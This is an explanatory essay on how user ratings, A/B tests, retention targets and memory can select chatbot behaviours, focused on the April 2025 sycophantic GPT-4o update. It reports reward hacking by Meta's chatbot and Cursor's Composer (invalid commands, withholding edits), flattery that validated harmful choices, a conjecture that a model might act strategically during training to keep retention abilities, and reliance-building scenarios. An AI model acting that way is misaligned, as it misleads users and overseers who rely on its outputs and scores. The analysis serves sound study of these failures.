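# How User Feedback Selects AI Behaviors That Keep Themselves in Use

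## What does it mean for user feedback to select an AI's behavior?

Companies that run AI chatbots use people's reactions to them to decide which versions to train, release and withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a handful of candidate updates to its model GPT-4o on some of its users. People preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, and OpenAI released it to everybody, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company withdrew the update within days, after complaints that the chatbot now flattered people absurdly.

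Ratings, return visits, session length, cancellations and complaints are *deployment feedback* when they influence how later models are trained or which models are released or retired. *Selection* happens when variants differ, a developer keeps or copies some more than others, and later versions resemble the ones they came from. The worry is that this process can favor behaviors that make people attached to a chatbot, even if nobody, including the chatbot, intends that.

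### How developers build and update a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called *pre-training*, the developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions.

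OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account of the April update, describes the next two stages of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses to a prompt, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

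Each such score is a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for behavior, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. People can't judge every response generated during training, so developers often collect a smaller number of human judgments and use them to train a *preference model*, a separate model that predicts which responses people prefer. Its predictions, including the wrong ones, then serve as a reward signal.

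Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs safety checks and automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and staff try the model to judge how it feels to use. OpenAI then runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. If the results satisfy the company, everyone gets the update. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name, and each update combined many smaller changes.

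"Usage patterns" include user retention and engagement. *User retention* is the share of users who return within a stated period, such as a day or a week. *Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days active. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson defended it by saying that people come back to something useful.

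People often return to an AI because it helps them, but they may also return because it flatters them, and a return rate cannot distinguish the two. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. *Attachment* is an emotional bond with a particular system that makes its loss or replacement distressing. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes less obvious ways to retain users, such as proposing a follow-up question when the user already has an answer, or avoiding "I don't know" so that users don't try a competitor. The essay's claim that retention and engagement are the main metrics in most chatbot A/B tests is an inference from how consumer software companies usually work. The essay also acknowledges that such a test is a weak tool, because it yields only about one bit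 of information per proposed update, which is whether to ship it.

### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection*, and these are the standard short statement of what selection needs. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population evolves.

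That list does not include genes, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would also work. He also points out that selection does not require scarcity. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster, selection occurs even when both have more broth than they can eat. Anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. For chatbots, at least three things could count as the "population".

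| Population | Variation | Differential success | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses during training | One prompt yields many different answers | Reward signals score some answers higher | Changed weights make later answers resemble the high scorers |
| Versions of a model | Engineers prepare candidates with different training recipes | Tests and user behavior influence which one ships | The next version reuses weights, data, recipe or reward signals |
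| Products | Rival chatbots differ in tone, memory and price | Some win more users and revenue | Successors and imitators keep what worked |

The idea of selection fits responses most closely, although one response doesn't directly produce another. Later responses resemble earlier ones through the model's weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to improve a score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems. It lists replacement by developers and users after deployment as a pressure that could matter more in future.

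At the level of whole versions, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats trained models as the organisms. Developers copy, modify, deploy and abandon them, and descendants inherit weights, architecture, training recipe or data. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that high-scoring models attract more use and so leave more descendants, though it simulates abstract beliefs rather than actual models. According to OpenAI's description of its updates, post-training starts from a base model, so a new version of GPT-4o may resemble the last one more because they share data and reward signals than because it inherited weights directly. Lewontin's conditions allow either kind of inheritance.

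Products fit the idea of selection most loosely, because there are few of them and they "inherit" traits only by imitation. Some do succeed more than others, however. In October 2025 Turley told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

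Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrects Lewontin's wording in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showing that the trait must be heritable but success need not be. If height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, the next generation is taller even if height no longer brings any advantage. A chatbot's manner could likewise persist after users stop rewarding it.

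Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes selection from culling, in which some individuals die and none reproduce. A single A/B test is culling, but it becomes part of an evolutionary process when the developer builds the next candidates from the winner.

On Godfrey-Smith's account, chatbot behaviors can undergo selection even though engineers design chatbots on purpose and a company, not nature, does the choosing. He sees no theoretical importance in the division between natural and artificial selection, and he allows variation to be directed rather than random. He adds that selection may explain less when variation is directed, and this concern applies to chatbots. If engineers set out to make a model warm and succeeded, their intentions explain its warmth. Selection explains more when a trait began as an unintended side effect of another change and user behavior helped it persist.

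What selection improves is the score, whatever the score happens to measure. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work this out for a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation one action succeeds for everybody, action *a* with probability *p* and action *b* otherwise, and those who chose wrongly have no offspring. If a fraction *f* chooses *a*, and each successful member has *m* offspring, expected log growth per generation is

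log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest at *f* = *p*. At any other value the population loses

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If members generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that an evaluator scores best, but the evaluator has the wrong target (say, 0.8 when *p* is 0.5), their behavior moves toward 0.8. The measured score keeps rising, but a loss of about 0.22 per generation remains. Trying more variants only moves the population to the wrong target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Lo and Zhao's agents generate and choose their own variants, while a chatbot in an A/B test does not, so the result applies to chatbots by analogy. A company that tests more updates against return visits will get more return visits, but its chatbot will become more useful only to the extent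 that usefulness and return visits rise together.

### A behavior, a model and a product can each outlive the others

Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which gets copied, from the entity that interacts with the environment as a whole and whose success or failure determines how much copying takes place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls this entity the interactor, a term from David Hull. A ChatGPT user interacts with a whole version of a model inside an app, and rates or abandons it as a whole. Later versions inherit data, recipes and weights, and particular behaviors along with them. So a behavior can spread because it was part of a version that succeeded for other reasons.

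Something like this happened after OpenAI withdrew the April update. The company went back to a version from late March, which was also too sycophantic by chief executive Sam Altman's description of "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy remained after the withdrawal because it was in the same version as these skills, which had nothing to do with flattery.

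A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Before fully withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, a less validating model. Some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend, and by mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT with a choice of personalities. ChatGPT continued on a different model, and the warmth came back as an option.

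A behavior can even spread from one company's model to another's. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for a volatile, sometimes hostile persona named Sydney. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney shows that a behavior can persist without the model or product in which it first appeared. It isn't an example of selection by user approval, because it spread through notoriety rather than by retaining users, and developers now usually train against the pattern.

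These distinctions matter for any claim of *entrenchment*, which means that a system has become harder to change or remove because it has been used. If people grow attached to one model, that model may become hard to withdraw. If a company's customers depend on its app, the app is entrenched, but the company can replace the underlying model much more easily.

### Explaining persistence without a goal

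A *goal-free explanation* explains why a behavior persists without assuming that the system wants, plans or represents that outcome. Suppose one version of a chatbot ends most answers with an offer to do more. People return to it slightly more often, so the company ships that version and reuses the same data in later training. The habit persists because of its effect on users, whether or not the chatbot cares if they come back. Lewontin's faster-dividing bacteria likewise become more common without having goals.

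The people involved do have goals, of course. Developers want a successful product and users want help or company. "Goal-free" describes the explanation of the system's part only, and such an explanation can be sufficient without being true. A model that did plan to keep its users might produce the same retention figures. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* raises that possibility in an aside: models know roughly how developers train and deploy them, and one that knew it had to do well in an A/B test might act during training to preserve abilities that help with retention. Usage data alone will not settle which account is right. (Whether a behavior that persists because of its effects thereby has a function, or even a purpose, is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

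### Losing influence without an adversary

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning on a much larger scale. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labor and thought to run. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over that work, the systems need people less, and people's deliberate control weakens along with that need. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Failures in one system then spread to others, as when companies use economic power to shape regulation. Eventually, people could lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues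 regard as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues say this process doesn't require AI systems to deliberately seek power, because ordinary incentives to adopt useful technology are enough. They give the example of companionship, where AI can supply unlimited patience and affection that few people can get from other humans. They also write that some cultural practices spread because they benefit people and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses, and that A/B testing has already helped make online content more addictive.

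A feedback loop that favors dependence is therefore a possible mechanism for part of their thesis. If reliance brings people back, and developers use return visits to help decide which versions to keep, they will tend to keep versions that encourage reliance, and withdrawal will become harder as reliance grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative left. The paper describes this outcome as avoidable through independent fallback systems, staff who retain their skills, and tested transition procedures.

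Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the individual case a mathematical form. An AI advisor can only send messages, and ε is the fraction of a person's behavior that follows them. After each message, reliance becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

In each round, a share δ of the person's existing reliance fades, and the advisor's message adds a share η of the gap between existing and full reliance. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η. If both values stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), so with δ at 0.05, raising η from 0.05 to 0.15 means the person follows the advice three quarters of the time instead of half. Oberman rewards the advisor for approval in each round. Building reliance gives up some reward now for more later, so it is worthwhile only if the advisor gives enough weight to later rounds. In his worked example, the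 best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

The advisor in Oberman's model follows the best long-run policy, but a goal-free explanation can't assume such foresight. Selection might take its place. A developer who compares versions by how many users remain after a month could end up keeping the ones that built reliance, even if no version planned ahead. This is conjecture, and Oberman's model is a simplification without data, in which a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that the potential for disempowerment in user feedback data from real conversations had risen over time, though the reasons are uncertain. Even a proven rise in personal reliance would fall well short of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who consults a chatbot about every decision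 still votes, earns and spends, whereas their argument depends on institutions no longer needing people to do these things.

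## How does feedback from users change which behaviors survive?

Users' reactions change AI products in at least five ways. A developer can train a model on ratings, choose between versions with an A/B test, set targets that guide what its staff build, let the product adapt to each user through memory, and decide which models to keep available.

| Channel | What varies | What the developer measures | Who or what chooses | Speed |
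|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Responses to similar prompts | Reactions, accepted suggestions, follow-up messages | Training software, using rewards that engineers define | Hours to months |
| Release by A/B test | Candidate versions | Return visits, amount of use, acceptance | A product team | About a week or more per test |
| Product targets | Features and projects | Active users, growth | Managers | Weeks to months |
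| Memory | Responses to one person | Often nothing, though software stores what the person said | The model, working from stored notes, and the user | From one conversation to the next |
| Model availability | Models on offer at the same time | Share of use, complaints | Executives | Months to years |

### Training on ratings and reactions

When a developer uses ratings as a reward signal, their effect depends on how much they count beside the other signals. Engineers set this with a reward weight, a number separate from the weights inside the network. An example with invented numbers shows what the reward weight does. Someone asks a chatbot about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.80 on the primary signal, which stands for accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.60 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.60 and 0.90. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining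 1 − *w*, the total scores are

candid: 0.80(1 − *w*) + 0.60*w* = 0.80 − 0.20*w*

flattering: 0.60(1 − *w*) + 0.90*w* = 0.60 + 0.30*w*

Training favors the flattering reply once *w*, the weight on approval, is above 0.40. Raising *w* from 0.39 to 0.41 therefore makes training reinforce flattery instead of candor, although users like each reply exactly as much as before. Each prompt has its own threshold, so a real model would shift toward flattery on more and more prompts as *w* rose, rather than on all of them at once. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 update, saying that new signals had diluted the primary one.

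Meta tested different reward weights on its Meta AI chatbot, where users can react to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict whether a response would get a heart, and used the prediction as a reward signal. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, gave the heart signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to the three resulting chatbots.

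Hearts are rare, at about 100 per 100,000 messages. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7 percent and the average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28 percent, to about 128 per 100,000 messages, and the score fell by 16 percent. The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain: its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person may send many.

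Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a friendly exchange, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one in the training data. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 and then 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot with the highest heart weight ended every turn with a goodbye. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on session length would presumably have had the opposite effect, so how user feedback changes behavior depends on which kind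 of feedback is used.

Meta chose hearts as a reward signal partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot both give hearts and come back. Han and colleagues note that retention is harder to model because it is so long-term, whereas a heart belongs to one response. Return visits can therefore influence training even when no reward signal measures them, because developers choose other signals as proxies for them.

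Coding tools run this loop much faster. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

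0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore favors a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent, and silence otherwise. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next training step. The model trained on this feedback made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

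By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's software collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into reward signals and adjusts the network's weights. Cursor then releases the new version if automated tests show that nothing important has become worse. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

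The fast cycle also produced two cases of reward hacking. Composer often issues commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid command. A failed attempt brought a negative reward while an invalid command brought none, so training made invalid commands more likely on tasks where Composer would probably fail. In the other case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a lower score by not writing code. Training favored clarifying questions over risky edits, and Composer made edits less often until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

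Composer could have learned the trick with broken commands without having a goal, because a broken command earned a higher reward than failing did. Jackson and colleagues nonetheless write that Composer "figured out" the trick. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if a reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That condition is easier to meet in programming than in conversation. Composer's users respond within about an hour, often after they have seen whether the code works. Someone who gets flattering advice about a marriage may not learn whether it was any good until months later, long after rating it.

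### Choosing a release by A/B test

An A/B test selects a whole version of a model, including all its side effects. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a feature much like Cursor Tab, and GitHub trains dozens of candidate models for it every month. Candidates first go through automated tests and daily use by engineers at GitHub and its parent company Microsoft. The most promising then handle a small percentage of real requests, and the team compares how fast they are and how often developers accept or hide their suggestions. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May 2025 model over that summer. The model that replaced it in November showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 26.5 percent higher.

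The results of such a test can look good even when developers find the tool too disruptive, as happened with an earlier release. GitHub's April model showed 17.9 percent more suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted a larger share of them and hid a smaller share. But developers complained that the tool interrupted them too much, and GitHub made the May model offer suggestions less readily.

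Meta used A/B tests to improve engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically compared a new version with the current one for a week, giving each to 10 percent of traffic. It measured "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user was active, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions beat the one they were tested against, by as much as 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

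Version 12 was the exception. A preference model that Meta had trained on conversations with real users favored version 12's responses over its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. Another preference model, trained on internal conversations, favored them only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, and staff reduced the number by changing the raters' guidelines and the training data. Meta now treats a predicted win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

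People used the characters less within a week, so the A/B test revealed an excess that one of the preference models had missed. A behavior that increased use but harmed people later would look like an improvement in the same test.

Breadth and depth are both averages, and an average doesn't show whose behavior changed. In another invented example, 50 percent of a chatbot's users return on any given day. A new version raises this to 90 percent for 2 percent of users and changes nothing for the rest. The average becomes

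0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% = 50.8%.

With 100,000 users in each arm of the test, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.22 percentage points. A gain of 0.8 points is more than three times that, so the developer can be confident that the new version brings more people back. But the gain doesn't show whether every user became slightly more likely to return or a small group became much more likely to. In this hypothetical example, about 800 extra daily visits come from a group of 2,000 people. They may have found a tool they need for work every day, or they may have become unable to stop using it.

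The developer can check whether the gain is concentrated by counting the users who return on all seven days of a week, instead of looking only at the average. If each day is independent of the others, about 780 of the 100,000 users on the old version would do so. That number would rise to about 1,720 if the gain came from the 2 percent, but only to about 870 if everyone shared it equally. The developer already has the data for this count.

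Developers can also screen out a version before any user sees it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, the heart predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases that would get fewer hearts, along with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the heart score alone mainly captures positive tone.

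### Targets that direct what staff build

A product target influences which changes staff propose, before any are tested. If managers ask for more daily users, staff will propose features and training changes that they expect to raise that number, and most of the candidates that reach an A/B test will already tend to raise it.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, in a message sent with the October 2025 memo that set OpenAI's target for daily users. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees that OpenAI would delay other initiatives, including its advertising plans, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists greater speed, reliability and personalization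 among the improvements he wanted. Speed and reliability benefit almost any user. Personalization can be useful too, but it also makes a chatbot harder to replace with a competitor's that hasn't adapted to the user. The reports don't show that anyone at OpenAI set out to make users attached.

With Meta's social characters, the target shaped finer details of the product. In version 9, Meta let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version. Version 10 let the model decide when a picture would enrich the conversation, and breadth rose by another 2.1 percent, though other improvements in that version contributed. The target also shaped the human ratings, in which raters ranked responses by how engaging they were and marked needless refusals and formulaic phrases. Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of responses with a positive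 tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 percent to under 18 percent.

Many users would welcome fewer lectures, and greater engagement partly reflected a better product. People's intentions also explain much of this change. Meta's staff expected pictures to make conversations more engaging, tested them and kept them. The surge of emojis in version 12 is a better candidate for an explanation that doesn't involve goals, because it was a side effect that staff later had to reduce.

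### Adapting to one user through memory

A chatbot with a memory feature stores facts or summaries from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. This changes the answers without changing the model's weights. Suppose a user thanks the chatbot whenever it is encouraging and argues whenever it is critical. If the stored notes record a preference for encouragement, later answers will tend to be more encouraging, and the user's reactions to those answers may add to the notes. This can happen from one conversation to the next without an A/B test, and it changes only that user's answers.

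There is little public evidence about this channel. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. GitHub is exploring a version of its editing feature that would adjust how assertive it is with each developer, based on whether they accept, dismiss or ignore its suggestions. ChatGPT users can also choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", so some of the adaptation is deliberate.

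An assistant's memory resembles one individual learning more than selection in a population, because its notes connect a series of answers to a single user. Selection occurs if people whose assistants have richer memories of them return more often and the company expands the feature in response. Memory can also entrench an assistant, since a user who moves to a competitor may have to leave the notes behind.

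### Deciding which models stay available

Developers that offer several models at once eventually withdraw some of them. They can consider how many people still use a model and how strongly those people object to losing it. Few people still used GPT-4o, but they objected strongly. Fortune (2026) reported that devoted users had already saved the model from withdrawal once before OpenAI announced that it would retire it on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger.

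Even if all of these people had left ChatGPT, the overall daily return rate would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They influenced the earlier decision by protesting, which gives a small group with strong feelings much more weight than an average does. A low share of use is also an imperfect measure of how much people want a model, because many people use whatever the app gives them, and GPT-4o had stopped being the default in August 2025.

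### How small advantages accumulate

A small advantage can become a large one if it lasts. In a third invented example, two versions of a chatbot start with 100,000 users each. One keeps 92 percent of its users each week and the other keeps 90 percent. Nobody new arrives and nobody switches. After 52 weeks the numbers remaining are

100,000 × 0.92⁵² ≈ 1,309 and 100,000 × 0.90⁵² ≈ 417.

The first version now has about 76 percent of the remaining users, although its weekly retention was only two percentage points higher. It has also lost almost 99 percent of the users it started with, so a version can become dominant while both are shrinking.

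The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, gives a general rule for such changes. Its selection term is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is each population member's amount of some trait, *w* is its success, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how far trait and success rise and fall together. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to succeed more, negative if they tend to succeed less, and zero if everyone has the same amount of it. So a trait becomes more common when it goes along with success, and the change is larger when that link is stronger relative to average success.

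In the third example, the members of the population are users, and *z* is 1 for someone on the first version and 0 for someone on the second. Success is the share of users who stay, which is 0.92 for the first version and 0.90 for the second, with an average of 0.91. The covariance in the first week is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, and dividing by 0.91 gives about 0.0055. The first version's share therefore rises from 50 percent to about 50.55 percent. Repeating the calculation with each week's new shares gives 76 percent after a year.

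A trait can covary with success without causing it, so a trait can persist because of what accompanies it, as sycophancy did in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. To find out whether flattery itself brings people back, a developer would have to test two versions that differ in flattery and as little else as possible.

The full Price equation has a second term, for changes to a trait as it passes from one generation to the next. In chatbots this term can be large, because engineers deliberately alter what they copy. Meta's staff cut back emojis in versions 13 to 15, and Cursor changed the reward that had favored broken commands. In the example above, a week of selection shifts the balance by about half a percentage point, while a developer can remove a behavior in a single release.

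The three invented examples also leave out other things. The reward example compares two fixed replies, while real training involves enormous numbers of prompts and a preference model that can be wrong about what people like. In the A/B example, the effect is the same every day, but a new feature may attract people only while it is new. The retention example assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave each week. In practice, the least interested people often leave first, which leaves a more loyal group and changes the weekly rates. People also join and switch, and developers rarely leave two versions unchanged for a year. None of the calculations includes users' welfare.

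## What went wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o?

OpenAI relied on users' reactions both to train new versions of GPT-4o and to choose which one to release in April 2025. The main accounts are OpenAI's short post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*; its longer post three days later; and the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

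### From many candidates to one release

OpenAI's engineers made many new versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had better intuition, and they were also working on the chatbot's memory. The company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, then tried those on some of its users. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred it to the other versions and were more likely to come back to it daily.

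HH also had to pass the hands-on trial by staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The automated tests gave OpenAI no reason to stop, but the company admits that none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Some OpenAI staff were uneasy about HH, but its scores were good and test users liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

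The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to its models, that "subtle changes" had made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. This may be a favorable description of the same eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but The Decoder reports that he also admitted it still "glazes too much", meaning it flatters people, and promised a fix.

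Complaints began right away. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fueled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions.

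By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies of both prompts that an outsider had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the original prompt, but the company later confirmed that the line about vibes had not caused the problem.

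On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow.

### Why training favored flattery

OpenAI's explanation centers on a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favor agreeable answers. The new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

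OpenAI has not explained how it turned ratings into a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that it trained a preference model to predict them. Such a model usually learns from pairs of responses, one of which a person chose over the other. A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so this model would have to predict the rating of each response separately, much as Meta's model predicted hearts. Lambert thinks the resulting signal was too easy to exploit. Reinforcement learning often makes the fastest progress on whichever score is easiest to raise. Adding a compliment is easier than solving a hard problem correctly. (Lambert goes further and claims that training "always" pursues the simplest reward, but the weight on each reward matters too.)

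Who gave the ratings may also have contributed. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT work this way. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer that an outside rater doesn't.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The business-plan example from the previous section shows how this could happen. There, training favored flattery once the weight on approval exceeded 0.40. Suppose that weight starts at zero and three changes each have the same effect as adding 0.15 to it. Training would still favor candor after any one change, but all three together would bring the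 weight to 0.45, and training would favor flattery. Memory and fresher data are not reward weights, so this is only an analogy, but it explains why a developer can test each change separately and still be surprised by the finished model.

### Two rounds of selection

Selection happened at two separate stages, training and release. Ratings influenced which responses training favored, and then test users' approval and return visits influenced which version OpenAI released to everyone.

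The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups as part of the evidence that the model was good. The test also measured return visits, which OpenAI doesn't say it trained on, but flattery could raise those too. HH would still have lost if test users had disliked the flattery enough.

HH's success doesn't prove that flattery brought people back. The update was also meant to improve problem-solving and memory, and either improvement could have made ChatGPT more useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined what went into HH blamed its sycophancy on the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. This is evidence of how HH became sycophantic, but it doesn't show why people returned to it.

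The division of labor at OpenAI also bears on whether anyone intended the model to be flattering. Lambert writes that many respected people in AI believed the company had made it flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees and calls it a training and evaluation error. He had spoken to leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories, and he reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". But the people who ran ChatGPT as a product did care about return rates, so retention could have influenced the release of HH even if the staff who trained it weren't thinking about retention.

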